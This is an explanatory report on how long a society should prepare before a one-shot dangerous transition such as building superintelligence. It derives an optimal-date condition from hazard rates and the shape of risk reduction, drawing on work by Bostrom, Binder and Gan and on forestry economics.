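# When delaying a dangerous transition pays: how the shape of risk reduction sets the best date

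## The choice between going now and preparing longer

One problem in the study of catastrophic risk is how long a society should prepare before a dangerous transition that it can attempt only once. Success would bring large and lasting benefits, including protection from other dangers, but failure would be a catastrophe with no recovery. The society can make the attempt now, or it can first spend some years preparing, which raises the chance of success. Waiting also delays the benefits, and some other disaster may strike before the attempt.

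Most writing on this problem concerns superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, but other dangerous transitions can involve the same choice. A geoengineering project, which would deliberately alter the climate on a large scale, might permanently remove much of the danger of global warming, or it might go badly wrong when first deployed. More years of study would make the project safer, but the warming would continue in the meantime.

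### State risk and step risk

State risk is the danger of being in a certain condition, and it accumulates as long as the condition lasts. *State vs. step risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum wiki, gives the example of asteroids. If nobody tries to deflect them, the chance that one of a given size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance of a hit by 2029. Step risk, which many writers call transition risk, is the danger of moving from one condition to another. A society incurs it once, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. So there is always a reason to reduce state risks early, but no general presumption for or against postponing a step.

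In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months. The risk of a fatal heart attack on any one day is small, but it adds up over time and slowly grows. The operation carries a much higher risk of death on a single day, but if it works, the patient gains many years in better health. The patient might postpone it in the hope of a more skilful surgeon or a safer method, but the disease and the poor health it causes would continue in the meantime.

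Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, in reply to writers who compare it to Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play roulette stays safe, but a heart patient who declines surgery still has heart disease. The strength of this reply depends on how ill the patient is. If the background danger is very small, the patient is close to healthy and can wait a long time for a very good surgeon.

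Some step risks pose no timing problem. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (Sandberg, 2017) treats a step as a sudden impulse of danger. On a graph of humanity's chance of survival over time, state risk appears as a steady decline and a step as a vertical drop. If the drop is equally deep at every date, and the decline continues afterwards as before, the date of the step does not affect the chance of surviving to a given later time. A society might as well postpone such a step indefinitely. The date matters when the step would end the decline, which is a reason to hurry, or when preparation would make the drop shallower, which is a reason to wait. If both are true, a society has to weigh the two reasons against each other.

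### Hazard rates

A hazard rate measures state risk as the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, a society has a 99 percent chance of surviving the first year and, if it does, a 99 percent chance of surviving the second. Its chance of surviving a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. The yearly risks cannot be added up to a 100 percent chance of catastrophe, because each year's 1 percent applies only if the society has survived until then.

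If the danger acts continuously at a constant yearly rate h, the chance of surviving t years is e<sup>−ht</sup>, where e is about 2.718. For 1 percent a year over a century, this is e<sup>−1</sup>, again about 37 percent. The average time until the catastrophe is 1/h, or 100 years here. Over short periods, adding the yearly risks is nearly right. Ten years at 1 percent a year carry a total risk of about 9.5 percent, compared with 10 percent by addition.

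If the hazard changes over time, the total hazard up to a date replaces ht in the formula. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that a civilisation has some chance of lasting indefinitely only if this total stays finite, which roughly means that the hazard must eventually fall toward zero. Under a constant hazard, however small, catastrophe is certain in the end. Never making the transition is therefore not safe either, although catastrophe may take a long time to arrive.

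Researchers can also use the formula in reverse, to infer a limit on the hazard from a record of survival. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) applied this method to the at least 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. If the natural extinction rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would be about 10 percent. They concluded that the natural rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000, or a little over 0.1 percent per century. The bound covers asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural dangers that nobody has yet identified, but not nuclear war or other human-made dangers, which have no comparable track record.

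The hazard depends on whose loss counts. Bostrom's paper concerns the lives of people who already exist, so his hazard is the rate at which individuals die. He takes the average remaining life to be 40 years, which gives a hazard of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. This is more than two thousand times the probable upper limit on the annual risk of natural extinction, and a person who faced it every year would have an 8 percent chance of living another century.

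### The model and its assumptions

The timing problem involves four quantities. The transition risk, p(t), is the probability that the transition ends in catastrophe if the society makes it at date t. The success probability, S(t), is 1 − p(t). The background hazard, h, is the yearly rate of catastrophe from other causes before the transition. The discount rate, ρ (rho), is the yearly rate at which a later success loses value for reasons such as impatience. It excludes the background hazard because h already covers the chance that nobody survives to enjoy the benefits.

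Suppose the background risk h is 1 percent a year, the discount rate ρ is zero and the transition risk today is 20 percent. An attempt today has an 80 percent chance of success. To succeed in ten years, the society must first survive the decade, which has a probability of about 90.5 percent, and then make the transition safely. If preparation has cut the transition risk to 10 percent by then, the overall chance is 0.905 × 0.90, or about 81 percent, so waiting is slightly better. If preparation has cut the risk only to 15 percent, the overall chance is about 77 percent, and going now is better. The two options are equally good if the risk falls to about 11.6 percent. Even if it falls to 10 percent, a discount rate of 1 percent a year would favor going now, because the 81 percent chance in ten years would be worth only as much as a 74 percent chance today.

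This arithmetic assumes that the society makes a single attempt and cannot reverse it. Bostrom grants that superintelligence may instead arrive through a long series of advances and deployments, with no launch day. He uses a single date because it shows the structure more clearly, and he expects the same considerations to apply to messier cases. That is plausible, but it matters that people in a gradual process could see early signs of trouble and stop partway.

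The model also assumes that the society can choose its date. Bostrom compares this to turning a knob to the right setting, and says that nobody has such a knob. Different actors want different dates, and trying to delay can backfire, for instance by driving the work underground or into less cooperative countries. He therefore does not think that his results alone support any particular policy. The model's best date is a standard for judging how early or late the actual date is likely to be, but it does not show whether anyone could safely move that date.

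A further assumption is that the society knows in advance how the transition risk will fall and how large the hazard will be, so it can choose a date today and keep to it. In practice people learn as they prepare. Bostrom points out that once safety tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, the society needs a policy instead of a fixed date. That policy might be to launch if the tests go well and keep working if they go badly.

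Finally, success ends the background hazard. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a superintelligence that reliably pursued good ends would not itself be a threat and would be capable enough to remove the remaining threats. Other transitions lack this property. The invention of nuclear weapons, for example, was a kind of step, but it created a state risk that has accumulated ever since. Bostrom's model is less demanding, since success lowers the yearly death rate from 1/40 to 1/1,400, roughly the rate among healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, rather than to zero. If a transition leaves the old dangers in place, there is much less reason to hurry.

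### Where the model comes from

The distinction between state and step risks became familiar through Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, although the philosopher Nick Beckstead had mentioned it a year earlier. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to one of the book's chapters, Bostrom judged the state risk of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself. This was a large part of why he thought faster progress in computer hardware, which would bring advanced AI sooner, was probably bad for the long-term future. He added that anyone who cares only about people now alive has a reason to prefer speed, because advanced technology might save those people from dying in the coming decades.

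The best date depends on how fast the step risk falls, as well as on how large the risks are. In 2021 Binder published a short model that includes this rate. Bostrom, reviewing earlier work, describes it as a minimalist model that weighs accumulated background risk against the one-off risk of superintelligence, and in which the best date is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

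Most work before 2026 took the impersonal perspective, which gives weight to all the generations that might ever live. On that view, an early catastrophe forfeits an enormous future, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile if they made the catastrophe less likely. In his 2026 paper, he asks the same question on behalf of existing people only. This mainly changes the hazard. Humanity may be fairly secure for centuries, but everyone now alive would die in that time, so waiting is far worse for existing people than for the species. He also counts the years that people live before the transition, which Binder's model leaves out.

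### Four shapes of risk reduction

Two societies can face the same transition risk today and the same lower risk in twenty years, and still have different best dates. Suppose the risk is 50 percent now and 10 percent after twenty years, with a background hazard of 1 percent a year and no discounting. Going now gives a 50 percent chance of success, and going in year twenty gives about 74 percent. If most of the improvement comes early and the risk is down to 15 percent by year ten, an attempt that year has a 77 percent chance, which is better than either. If nothing improves until a discovery in year twenty, an attempt in year ten has a 45 percent chance, which is worse than going now.

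The simplest pattern is diminishing returns. People solve the easiest problems first, so each year of preparation removes less risk than the year before. The society should wait as long as another year's gain outweighs the harm of waiting, then go. If even the first year's gain is too small, it should go now. It is uncertain whether real preparation follows this pattern. McAleese expects some diminishing returns in AI safety research, but he also expects the number of researchers to grow and their work to become more relevant as the decisive systems get closer. He guesses that, together, these effects make risk fall by roughly the same amount each year.

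Some of the transition's risk may remain however long the society prepares. Once preparation has brought the risk close to this floor, waiting longer adds background danger and makes the transition almost no safer. If the floor is high, the society may question whether to make the transition at all. If only eventual success counts, even a poor chance is better than none. Never making the transition can be best only if life without it is valuable enough in itself that the society would rather keep that life than risk it.

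On an S-shaped curve, early preparation reduces risk only slightly, perhaps because researchers lack the right tools or have nothing realistic to study. Progress then becomes rapid and later slows again. A society that looked only one year ahead would see little benefit from waiting and go immediately, although it might do much better to wait for the rapid progress. A society therefore has to compare going now with going at a date that may be decades away.

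The most extreme pattern is a sudden step, in which the risk barely changes until a breakthrough and then drops at once. The worst plan is to go shortly before the breakthrough, because the society has then suffered nearly all the losses from waiting without getting the drop in risk. It should go either today or as soon as the breakthrough arrives, depending on how large the drop is and how many years away it is.

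## The condition that marks the best date

The same calculation finds the best date for every shape of risk curve. Give a successful transition made today a value of 1 and a catastrophe a value of 0, and leave aside for now any value that people enjoy while they wait. A plan to go at date t is worth the chance of success, times the chance of surviving until then, times a factor for discounting:

V(t) = S(t) × e<sup>−ht</sup> × e<sup>−ρt</sup> = S(t)e<sup>−δt</sup>,

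where δ (delta) is the waiting cost rate, h + ρ. Danger and impatience reduce the value in exactly the same way. A hazard of 1 percent a year with no discounting leads to the same best date as a hazard of 0.2 percent with a discount rate of 0.8 percent.

Now suppose the society postpones the attempt slightly. Its chance of success grows at the yearly rate S′(t), which is the slope of the success curve. Meanwhile, the attempt loses value at the yearly rate δ, which costs the society δS(t) a year. In calculus, the two effects together are

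V′(t) = e<sup>−δt</sup>[S′(t) − δS(t)].

The exponential factor is always positive, so waiting a little longer helps when S′ is larger than δS and hurts when it is smaller. At an interior optimum, meaning a best date after today and before never, the bracket must equal zero. Otherwise a slightly earlier or later attempt would be better. Dividing by S(t) gives the condition

S′(t)/S(t) = δ.

The left side is the proportional gain from waiting, which is the yearly growth of the success probability as a fraction of its present level. The society should keep preparing while this growth is faster than δ and begin the transition when it has slowed to δ.

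The size of the prize does not appear in the condition. If success were worth a thousand times as much, V would be a thousand times larger at every date, and the best date would not change. A disaster during the wait forfeits the same prize as a failed transition, so a larger prize makes both equally worse. If the impersonal perspective favors longer waits in this model, the reason must be a lower hazard or a lower discount rate.

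### The one-year test

In practice, the society should wait another year if next year's chance of success, divided by this year's, is more than e<sup>δ</sup>, where δ is the annual rate of loss from waiting. When δ is small, e<sup>δ</sup> is about 1 + δ. If δ is 1 percent, a society with an 80 percent chance of success today needs a chance above about 80.8 percent next year to justify waiting, while a society with a 40 percent chance today needs only a little over 40.4 percent. A society whose attempt would probably fail has less to lose by waiting, because waiting endangers only the success it could otherwise have had.

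A year may be too long a step if conditions are changing quickly. If nearly all the useful preparation will be complete in three months, a year's delay could look like a loss even though a three-month delay would be worthwhile. The society can apply the same test to a month or a week, with δ scaled down to match.

Because S = 1 − p, the condition can also be written in terms of risk:

−p′(t)/(1 − p(t)) = δ.

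The numerator is the number of percentage points of risk that a year's preparation removes, and the denominator is the chance of success. An easy mistake is to put the risk itself in the denominator, which means comparing δ with the percentage by which the risk is falling. Binder's condition, as Bostrom words it, concerns the proportional rate of safety improvement, which is right if "safety" means the probability of success. But in Bostrom's own model, the rate of safety progress is the fraction of the remaining risk that a year's work removes, and comparing that fraction with the hazard would often give the wrong answer.

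Suppose each year of waiting loses 1 percent of the value of a successful transition. If the risk is 1 percent and halves each year, progress is very fast, but a year's wait raises the chance of success only from 99 to 99.5 percent, so the society should go now. If the risk is 90 percent and falls each year by only a hundredth of its current level, a year's wait raises the chance of success from 10 to 10.9 percent. This is a proportional gain of 9 percent, so the society should wait.

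| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk, as a share of the risk | Success today | Success in a year | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 99% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 55% | 10% |
| 90% | 1% | 10% | 10.9% | 9% |

The proportional fall in risk, multiplied by the odds of failure, p/(1 − p), equals the proportional rise in the chance of success. At a risk of 50 percent the odds are 1, so the two rates are equal. The proportional fall in risk overstates the case for waiting when the risk is below 50 percent and understates it when the risk is higher.

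The same comparison works for a transition that takes months. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company moving from a system that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. In his main scenario, this takes 18 months at full speed and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The company can pause development while continuing its safety research, but its existing system remains dangerous during the pause. A month's pause at the start adds enough knowledge to reduce all later danger by about 8 percent. This raises the chance of getting through the rest of development safely from 25 percent to about 28 percent, a proportional gain of roughly 12 percent. The danger from the existing system during that month is only about 0.2 percent, so the pause is well worth making. By about month 16,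 the existing system is much more dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to protect, so another month's pause would add more danger than it removes.

In Gan's model, the danger during a pause comes from the AI system itself, so safety research reduces that danger as well as the danger of the later steps. As a result, if a short pause lowers the total danger in his benchmark case, a longer pause at the same point lowers it further, and something else has to limit the pause's length, such as the need to stay ahead of a rival. In the simple model, by contrast, preparation does not reduce the background hazard. Each extra year of preparation can therefore bring a smaller gain in safety while adding the same background risk, which can produce a best date between starting the transition at once and delaying it as long as possible.

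### The line and the envelope

The condition has a simple picture on a logarithmic scale. Taking logarithms of the value of going at date t gives

ln V(t) = ln S(t) − δt.

On a plot of ln S against time, every point on a straight line with slope δ has the same value, because the higher chance of success at a later date exactly makes up for the longer wait. Higher lines have higher values, so the best date is where the highest line with this slope that still touches the curve meets it. The height of that line at today's date is the logarithm of the plan's value.

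Suppose a society has a 50 percent chance of success now, an 85 percent chance in ten years and a 90 percent chance in twenty. At a waiting cost rate δ of 1 percent, the highest line through any of these three points passes through year ten. That line reaches 94 percent by year twenty, above the society's 90 percent chance, so waiting until then is worse than acting in year ten. A higher δ would make the line steeper, and it would touch the curve at the same date or an earlier one.

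A date cannot be best at any constant waiting cost rate if the curve at that date lies below its upper concave envelope. This envelope is the path of a string stretched tightly over the top of the curve, which follows the curve where it bulges upward and crosses any dip in a straight line. A straight line lowered onto the curve can touch it only where the string does, so it never touches the curve at dates in the dips.

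This is because a date in a dip always has a better date on one side of it. Over the dip, the string runs straight from an earlier date to a later one, above the curve. Subtracting δt tilts the string and the curve together, so the string stays straight and the curve in the dip stays below it. No point on a straight line is higher than both of its ends, so any point in the dip is lower than at least one end, and going at that end's date is better.

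For example, suppose the chance of success is 50 percent today and 90 percent in year twenty. For year ten to be best at some constant rate of loss from waiting, δ, the chance of success by then must be at least 67 percent, the geometric mean of 50 and 90 (the square root of their product). If it is only 60 percent, either today or year twenty is better. The line between those two dates rises at about 2.9 percent a year. If the curve stays below that line between those dates, today is better than year twenty when δ is above 2.9 percent and worse when δ is below it, so a small change in the estimated hazard can move the best date by two decades.

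### Log-concave curves

A curve is log-concave if its logarithm never bends upward. For a success curve, this means that the proportional gain from waiting never increases. Once the gain falls below δ, it cannot rise above δ again, so there is at most one interior optimum. (If the gain stays equal to δ for several years, all the dates in that period are equally good.) The society can rely on the one-year test when the curve is log-concave, because if one year is not worth waiting for, no later year will be.

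Diminishing returns are enough to guarantee this property, because S′ is then falling while S is rising, so S′/S falls. Bagnoli and Bergstrom (2004), in *Log-concave Probability and its Applications*, prove the corresponding result for cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability that a random quantity is below a certain level. S is itself such a function if the transition is certain to fail before some discovery and certain to succeed afterwards, because S(t) is then the probability that the discovery has arrived by date t.

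But a success curve can be log-concave without diminishing returns. Suppose the chance of success grows with the square of time, t, until it reaches 100 percent. Each year then adds more percentage points than the last, but the proportional gain, 2/t, falls from 20 percent a year in year ten to 10 percent in year twenty. Bagnoli and Bergstrom also show that the standard S-shaped curves, including the normal and logistic curves, are log-concave. On one logistic curve, the chance of success rises by 1.8 points a year when it is 10 percent, by 5 points at 50 percent and by 1.8 points at 90 percent. The proportional gain falls throughout, from 18 percent to 10 percent to 2 percent, even while the yearly gain in points is increasing.

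This result may not hold for a society that already has a good chance of success today. Those S-shaped curves start at or near zero, while this society's curve has the same shape on top of a raised base. A concave curve stays log-concave when raised, since its yearly gains in points still shrink. An S-shaped curve can lose log-concavity, because early on S hardly changes while S′ grows quickly, so the proportional gain rises before it falls. Some S-shaped curves are not log-concave even without a raised base. Bagnoli and Bergstrom give the example of the Cauchy distribution, which resembles the normal curve but makes extreme values much more common.

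When the proportional gain rises and then falls, it can equal δ at more than one date, and some of those dates are bad choices. In one example, success rises from about 50 percent to 90 percent along an S-shaped curve, with the fastest progress around year twenty, and the waiting cost rate δ is 1 percent. The proportional gain then equals 1 percent in both year twelve and year twenty-seven. Going in year twelve is worth 0.46, compared with 0.50 for going today and 0.67 for going in year twenty-seven. Year twelve is the worst date in the next sixty years, even though it satisfies the condition, because the society has by then lost value to more than a decade of waiting and the rapid progress is only beginning.

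If the proportional gain is falling as it passes δ, waiting helps before that date and hurts after it, so the date is a local optimum, meaning it is better than the dates just before and after it. If the gain is rising as it passes δ, waiting hurts before the date and helps after it, so a slightly earlier or later attempt would be better. A local optimum may not be the best date overall, since [some curves have two](#s-shaped-curves).

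Binder gave a similar warning in a footnote to his model. He wrote that once the proportional gain drops below the background hazard, further delay lowers humanity's chance of survival, but only locally. After a long enough wait, the chance of a safe transition might rise again by enough to justify the whole delay. Gan makes the same point about pauses in AI development. He chooses between two distant dates for a pause by adding up all the danger that would follow from each, because comparing neighboring dates cannot show which is better.

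Bagnoli and Bergstrom describe a used-car market with the same mathematical structure as the choice of date. Only the owner knows how good a car is, but the owner can pay a fixed fee for an honest appraisal. Owners of good cars do so, and the dividing line is the quality at which a car's advantage over the average of all worse cars equals the fee. There is one dividing line if this advantage grows steadily with quality, but some fees produce several if it alternately grows and shrinks. Likewise, a proportional gain that rises and falls will equal some rates of loss from waiting at several dates.

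### Going at once or never

The best choice may also be at one of the extremes, which economists call a corner solution. For a log-concave curve, going at once is best if the proportional gain from waiting starts at or below δ, because that gain never rises later. For example, a society with a 95 percent chance of success, and a risk of failure that falls by a tenth each year, gains about 0.5 percent by waiting a year. If δ is 1 percent, it should go immediately. In Bostrom's model, solving the condition can give a date that has already passed, in which case he sets the optimal wait to zero.

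For other curves, waiting can be best even if S(t) rises slowly at first. Going at once is best only if S(t) is at most S(0)e<sup>δt</sup> at every future date. On the logarithmic graph, this means that the line of slope δ through today's point lies on or above the whole curve. If δ is 1 percent a year, a society with a 50 percent chance today should wait if it knows that the chance will exceed about 61 percent in twenty years, whatever happens in between.

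If only eventual success counts, never making the transition cannot be best, because even a poor chance of success is better than none. Postponing forever is no better, because the chance of success cannot exceed 100 percent, so V(t) is at most e<sup>−δt</sup>, which shrinks toward zero as long as δ stays above some positive level. Bostrom finds that never launching superintelligence can be best when the initial risk is extremely high and safety hardly improves, but his model also counts [the value of life before the transition](#what-waiting-costs).

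The same reasoning limits how long the best wait can be. At the best date, the plan must be worth at least as much as going today, so S(t)e<sup>−δt</sup> must be at least S(0). Since S(t) cannot be more than 1, this requires

t ≤ ln(1/S(0))/δ.

With a 50 percent chance of success today, the limit on waiting is 693 years if the waiting cost rate is 0.1 percent a year and 69 years if it is 1 percent. At the 1 percent rate, a society with a 90 percent chance today should wait at most about ten and a half years, while one with a 1 percent chance might have reason to wait as long as 460 years. Much of the disagreement about very long delays can therefore come from different estimates of the chance of success today.

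These limits hold for every shape of curve, so they are loose. A society with a 50 percent chance of success today would break even by waiting the full 693 years only if success were certain by then. Most curves give a much earlier best date. If the rate of loss from waiting changes over time, its lowest future value still gives a valid limit.

Suppose that the hazard while waiting, δ, is zero and the transition risk halves every decade without ever reaching zero. There is then no best date, because waiting longer is always safer, and a society that always chose to wait would never make the transition. A small positive δ is enough to ensure that a best date exists.

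### The forester's rule

Foresters and economists studied the same condition long before anyone applied it to catastrophic risk. The owner of a growing forest gains timber by waiting, but could sell the timber now and earn interest on the proceeds. Fisher's *The theory of interest* (1930) compares cutting after nine years, for 900 cords of wood, with cutting after ten, for 1,000 cords. The extra year increases the harvest by about 11 percent, so at an interest rate of 5 percent the owner should wait. In a later year the forest might grow by only 2 percent, which is too little to justify waiting. The best time to cut is when growth has slowed to 5 percent, the interest rate.

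Fisher also graphed this choice, plotting the quantity of wood against time and adding a set of discount curves. Each discount curve joins quantities at different dates that have the same value today. The best date is where one of these curves just touches the growth curve. Discount curves bend upward on an ordinary graph but become straight lines on a logarithmic scale, which turns Fisher's graph into the line and curve described above.

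Helmedag (2018) quotes a modern textbook that states the rule in Fisher's form, in which the growth rate equals the interest rate, and calls it the Jevons/Fisher rule. The rule applies to a single crop of trees. An owner who can replant has a further reason to cut early, because the standing trees delay the next crop. A society that can attempt a transition only once is like an owner who can't replant, so the single-crop rule is the right comparison.

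Forest fires correspond to the background hazard. *The Optimality of Continuous Cover versus Rotation Forestry* (Pato, 2020) describes how Reed added them to the theory in 1984. Reed assumed that fires strike at a constant average rate and destroy all the timber, and showed that this affects the best cutting age in the same way as a higher discount rate. If replanting is free and the land has no other use, the owner should cut when the proportional growth rate of the trees equals the interest rate plus the yearly fire rate. Replacing timber with the chance of success, and fire with catastrophe, gives S′/S = ρ + h.

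The parallel also shows where the simple addition can fail. Pato finds that fire risk can lengthen the wait before cutting if burnt timber keeps some value. This is partly because each fire destroys less value, so less of the fire rate counts against waiting, and partly because of replanting, which has no counterpart here. Similarly, if a disaster would destroy only half of what a society could gain from the transition, its full yearly probability should not be added to δ.

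The danger may also change with time. Price (2011), in *When and to what extent do risk premia work?*, examines the practice of adding physical dangers to the discount rate, and treats threats that depend on the age of the trees as a separate case. In the timing problem, S′/S still equals the current hazard, δ(t), at an interior optimum. But a log-concave success curve no longer guarantees that the two cross only once. If the hazard falls over time, S′/S and δ(t) both decline, and they may cross more than once.

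A changing hazard can make a date in a dip the best one. Suppose again that the chance of success is 50 percent today, 60 percent in year ten and 90 percent in year twenty. If each year of waiting loses the same fraction of the value, year ten is always worse than at least one of the other two dates. But if the next decade is almost free of danger and the one after it carries a hazard of 10 percent a year, making the transition in year ten is worth 0.60, compared with 0.50 today and about 0.33 in year twenty. A society that expects a dangerous period may do best to make the transition just before it begins, even if its preparations are far from complete.

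## What waiting costs

The waiting cost rate δ is the background hazard plus the discount rate. Two people who agree on every fact about a transition can still use values of δ that differ by a factor of more than ten million if they disagree about whose losses count.

### How large the rate is

The impersonal perspective gives the lowest waiting cost. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered what humanity loses by delaying settlement of the universe. Stars burn unused in the meantime, but galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny share of their resources. He concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, which implies a waiting cost of about one part in a billion per year. This report treats that cost as a discount rate because it measures how fast the prize shrinks, not the risk of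 losing all of it.

That figure leaves out the background hazard a society would have to survive while it waited 10 million years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the natural extinction rate below 1 in 870,000 a year. A rate near that limit would still be about a thousand times larger than one in a billion. Human-made dangers may be much larger than natural ones. In a simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present hazard from technology at about 0.1 percent a year, to match a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007.

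At the other end, Bostrom's 2026 model of existing people combines a death rate of 2.5 percent a year with discount rates of 0 to 5 percent, so δ is between 2.5 and 7.5 percent. The table shows the longest a society should be willing to wait to raise its chance of success from 90 to 91 percent. It excludes discounting for impatience and the value of life during the wait.

| Losses that count | Yearly rate | Longest worthwhile wait |
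|---|---|---|
| Unused cosmic resources | 1 in a billion | 11 million years |
| Natural extinction | 1 in 870,000 | 9,600 years |
| Extinction at Stern's rate | 0.1% | 11 years |
| Deaths of existing people | 2.5% | 5 months |

The 2.5 percent is probably too high for short delays, because it assumes that people face the same risk of death every year. Bostrom also puts deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent of the world's 8 billion people. The two rates differ because most people now alive are young enough to survive the next few decades. About a third as many of them would therefore die during a delay of a year or two as the model implies, although the yearly rate would rise as they aged.

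The rate also varies from person to person. Healthy young adults can wait much longer than the elderly or the sick. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose from a failed transition. Bostrom argues that a policy that gives extra weight to the worse off should therefore favor an earlier date.

Some critics reject this way of counting altogether. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and mostly their well-being rather than their other preferences. Many people care about future generations, and Haggstrom expects most would refuse even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

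Bostrom had limited his claims in advance. A note at the head of the online version explains that he planned to analyze the impersonal perspective too, but set it aside because the text was already long. He adds that finding the best date all things considered would require taking other important factors into account. Haggstrom calls the paper's similar disclaimer a kind of deniability clause, and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which analysis to publish first. Including the impersonal perspective could greatly change the best date.

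Someone might also care equally about success for existing people, with a hazard of 2.5 percent a year, and success for humanity, with a hazard of 0.1 percent. The combined rate starts at 1.3 percent a year and falls to about 0.7 percent after fifty years, because by then most of the existing people have died and humanity's future makes up most of what is still at stake.

### Life before the transition

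People usually enjoy some value while they wait. To include it, let A be the value of carrying on forever without the transition, and C the value of a successful transition made today. In an appendix, Bostrom gives a formula for the value of going at date t, which in the present notation is

V(t) = A(1 − e<sup>−δt</sup>) + C S(t)e<sup>−δt</sup>.

The first term is the value of life up to the attempt, and the second is the value of the attempt. Now let κ (kappa) be A/C, the value of never making the transition divided by the value of a successful one made now. The formula can then be rearranged:

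V(t) = A + Ce<sup>−δt</sup>[S(t) − κ].

A society that never makes the transition gets A, so everything after the plus sign is what the attempt adds. It is positive only if the chance of success is above κ, which is therefore the break-even success probability. Setting the slope of V to zero gives the new condition for an interior optimum:

S′(t)/(S(t) − κ) = δ.

The old condition is the special case in which life before the transition has no value and κ is zero. A positive κ makes the left side larger, which favors waiting. For example, suppose a society has an 80 percent chance of success, that chance rises by one percentage point a year, and δ is 1.5 percent. If κ is zero, the left side is 1.25 percent, which is less than δ, so the society should go now. If κ is 20 percent, the left side is 1/60, or about 1.7 percent, which is more than δ, so the society should wait.

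Never attempting the transition is best exactly when the chance of success, S, stays at or below κ forever, which can happen if [a high risk floor](#curves-that-level-off-above-zero-risk) keeps the transition dangerous. In that case the bracket in the formula for V is never positive, so going is no better than staying put at any date. If S is above κ at some date, going at that date is better than never going.

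We can check this against Bostrom's simplest case, in which people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Then κ is 40/1,400, or about 2.9 percent, so launching immediately is better than never launching if the risk is below about 97 percent, the threshold he reports. If success would add only 20 years of life, κ would be 40/60, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

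Haggstrom is especially alarmed that Bostrom's model can favor an immediate launch when the risk of killing everyone is 95 percent. This happens if safety work makes no progress, because a 5 percent chance of success is above the break-even value, κ, of 2.9 percent. The result depends on treating 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and he also tries utility functions in which extra years add less and less. With his middle setting and no discounting, κ rises to about 7 percent, so a 5 percent chance of success no longer justifies an immediate launch.

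The size of the prize now affects the best date, because a larger prize means a smaller κ. But once κ is close to zero, the condition is nearly S′/S = δ, and making success another ten times as valuable hardly changes the date. Bostrom finds the same limit when he raises the quality of life after the transition.

The other results for log-concave curves also hold. If S′/S never increases while S grows, S′/(S − κ) never increases either once S is above κ, so there is still at most one interior optimum. For a society whose chance of success is already above κ, the upper limit on a reasonable wait becomes ln[(1 − κ)/(S(0) − κ)]/δ. With a 50 percent chance today and a δ of 1 percent, the limit is 69 years if κ is zero and 98 years if κ is 20 percent.

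### Why discounting can delay the date

Discounting raises δ, which favors going sooner, but it also raises the break-even success probability κ, which favors waiting. Most of the benefit of a longer life lies far in the future, so discounting reduces it more than it reduces the value of an ordinary life. In Bostrom's model, a 3 percent discount rate shrinks the value of a 40-year life to about 18 years and the value of a 1,400-year life to about 33, which raises κ from 2.9 to 56 percent.

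Which effect is stronger depends on what success would bring. If it would only lengthen life, people's lives next year would be much the same with or without it, and the extra years would come later. Impatient people would care less about those years and more about surviving the next few decades, so they would prefer a safer, later attempt. If success would also make life better, each year of waiting would delay that improvement, which gives impatient people a reason to hurry.

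The exact dividing line follows from Bostrom's formulas. He assumes that the risk falls as p(t) = p(0)e<sup>−rt</sup>, where r is the continuous rate of safety progress. Then S′ is rp, and the condition for the best date gives the risk at which the society should go:

p = δ(1 − κ)/(δ + r).

Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life before and after the transition, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates. Discounting raises the acceptable risk, and so hastens an interior date, only if

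q₁/q₀ − 1 > (m₀ − m₁)/r.

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the right side is about 0.23, so discounting makes the best date earlier if later life is more than about 23 percent better than life now. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, later life would have to be about 3.4 times as good as life now.

The next table shows the best wait when the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year. The waits of 9.4, 11.3 and 6.7 years appear in Bostrom's [tables of delays](#curves-with-diminishing-returns), and the others follow from his formulas.

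| Quality of life after success | No discounting | 3 percent discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

Without discounting, better quality of life makes almost no difference, because success already offers so many extra years that κ is close to zero. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the extra years count for much less and quality matters a great deal. Discounting can also switch the corner solution from going at once to never going. Suppose the risk is 50 percent and never falls, and success would lengthen life without improving it. Without discounting, it is best to go at once. At 3 percent, it is best never to go, because the 50 percent chance of success is below the break-even level of 56 percent.

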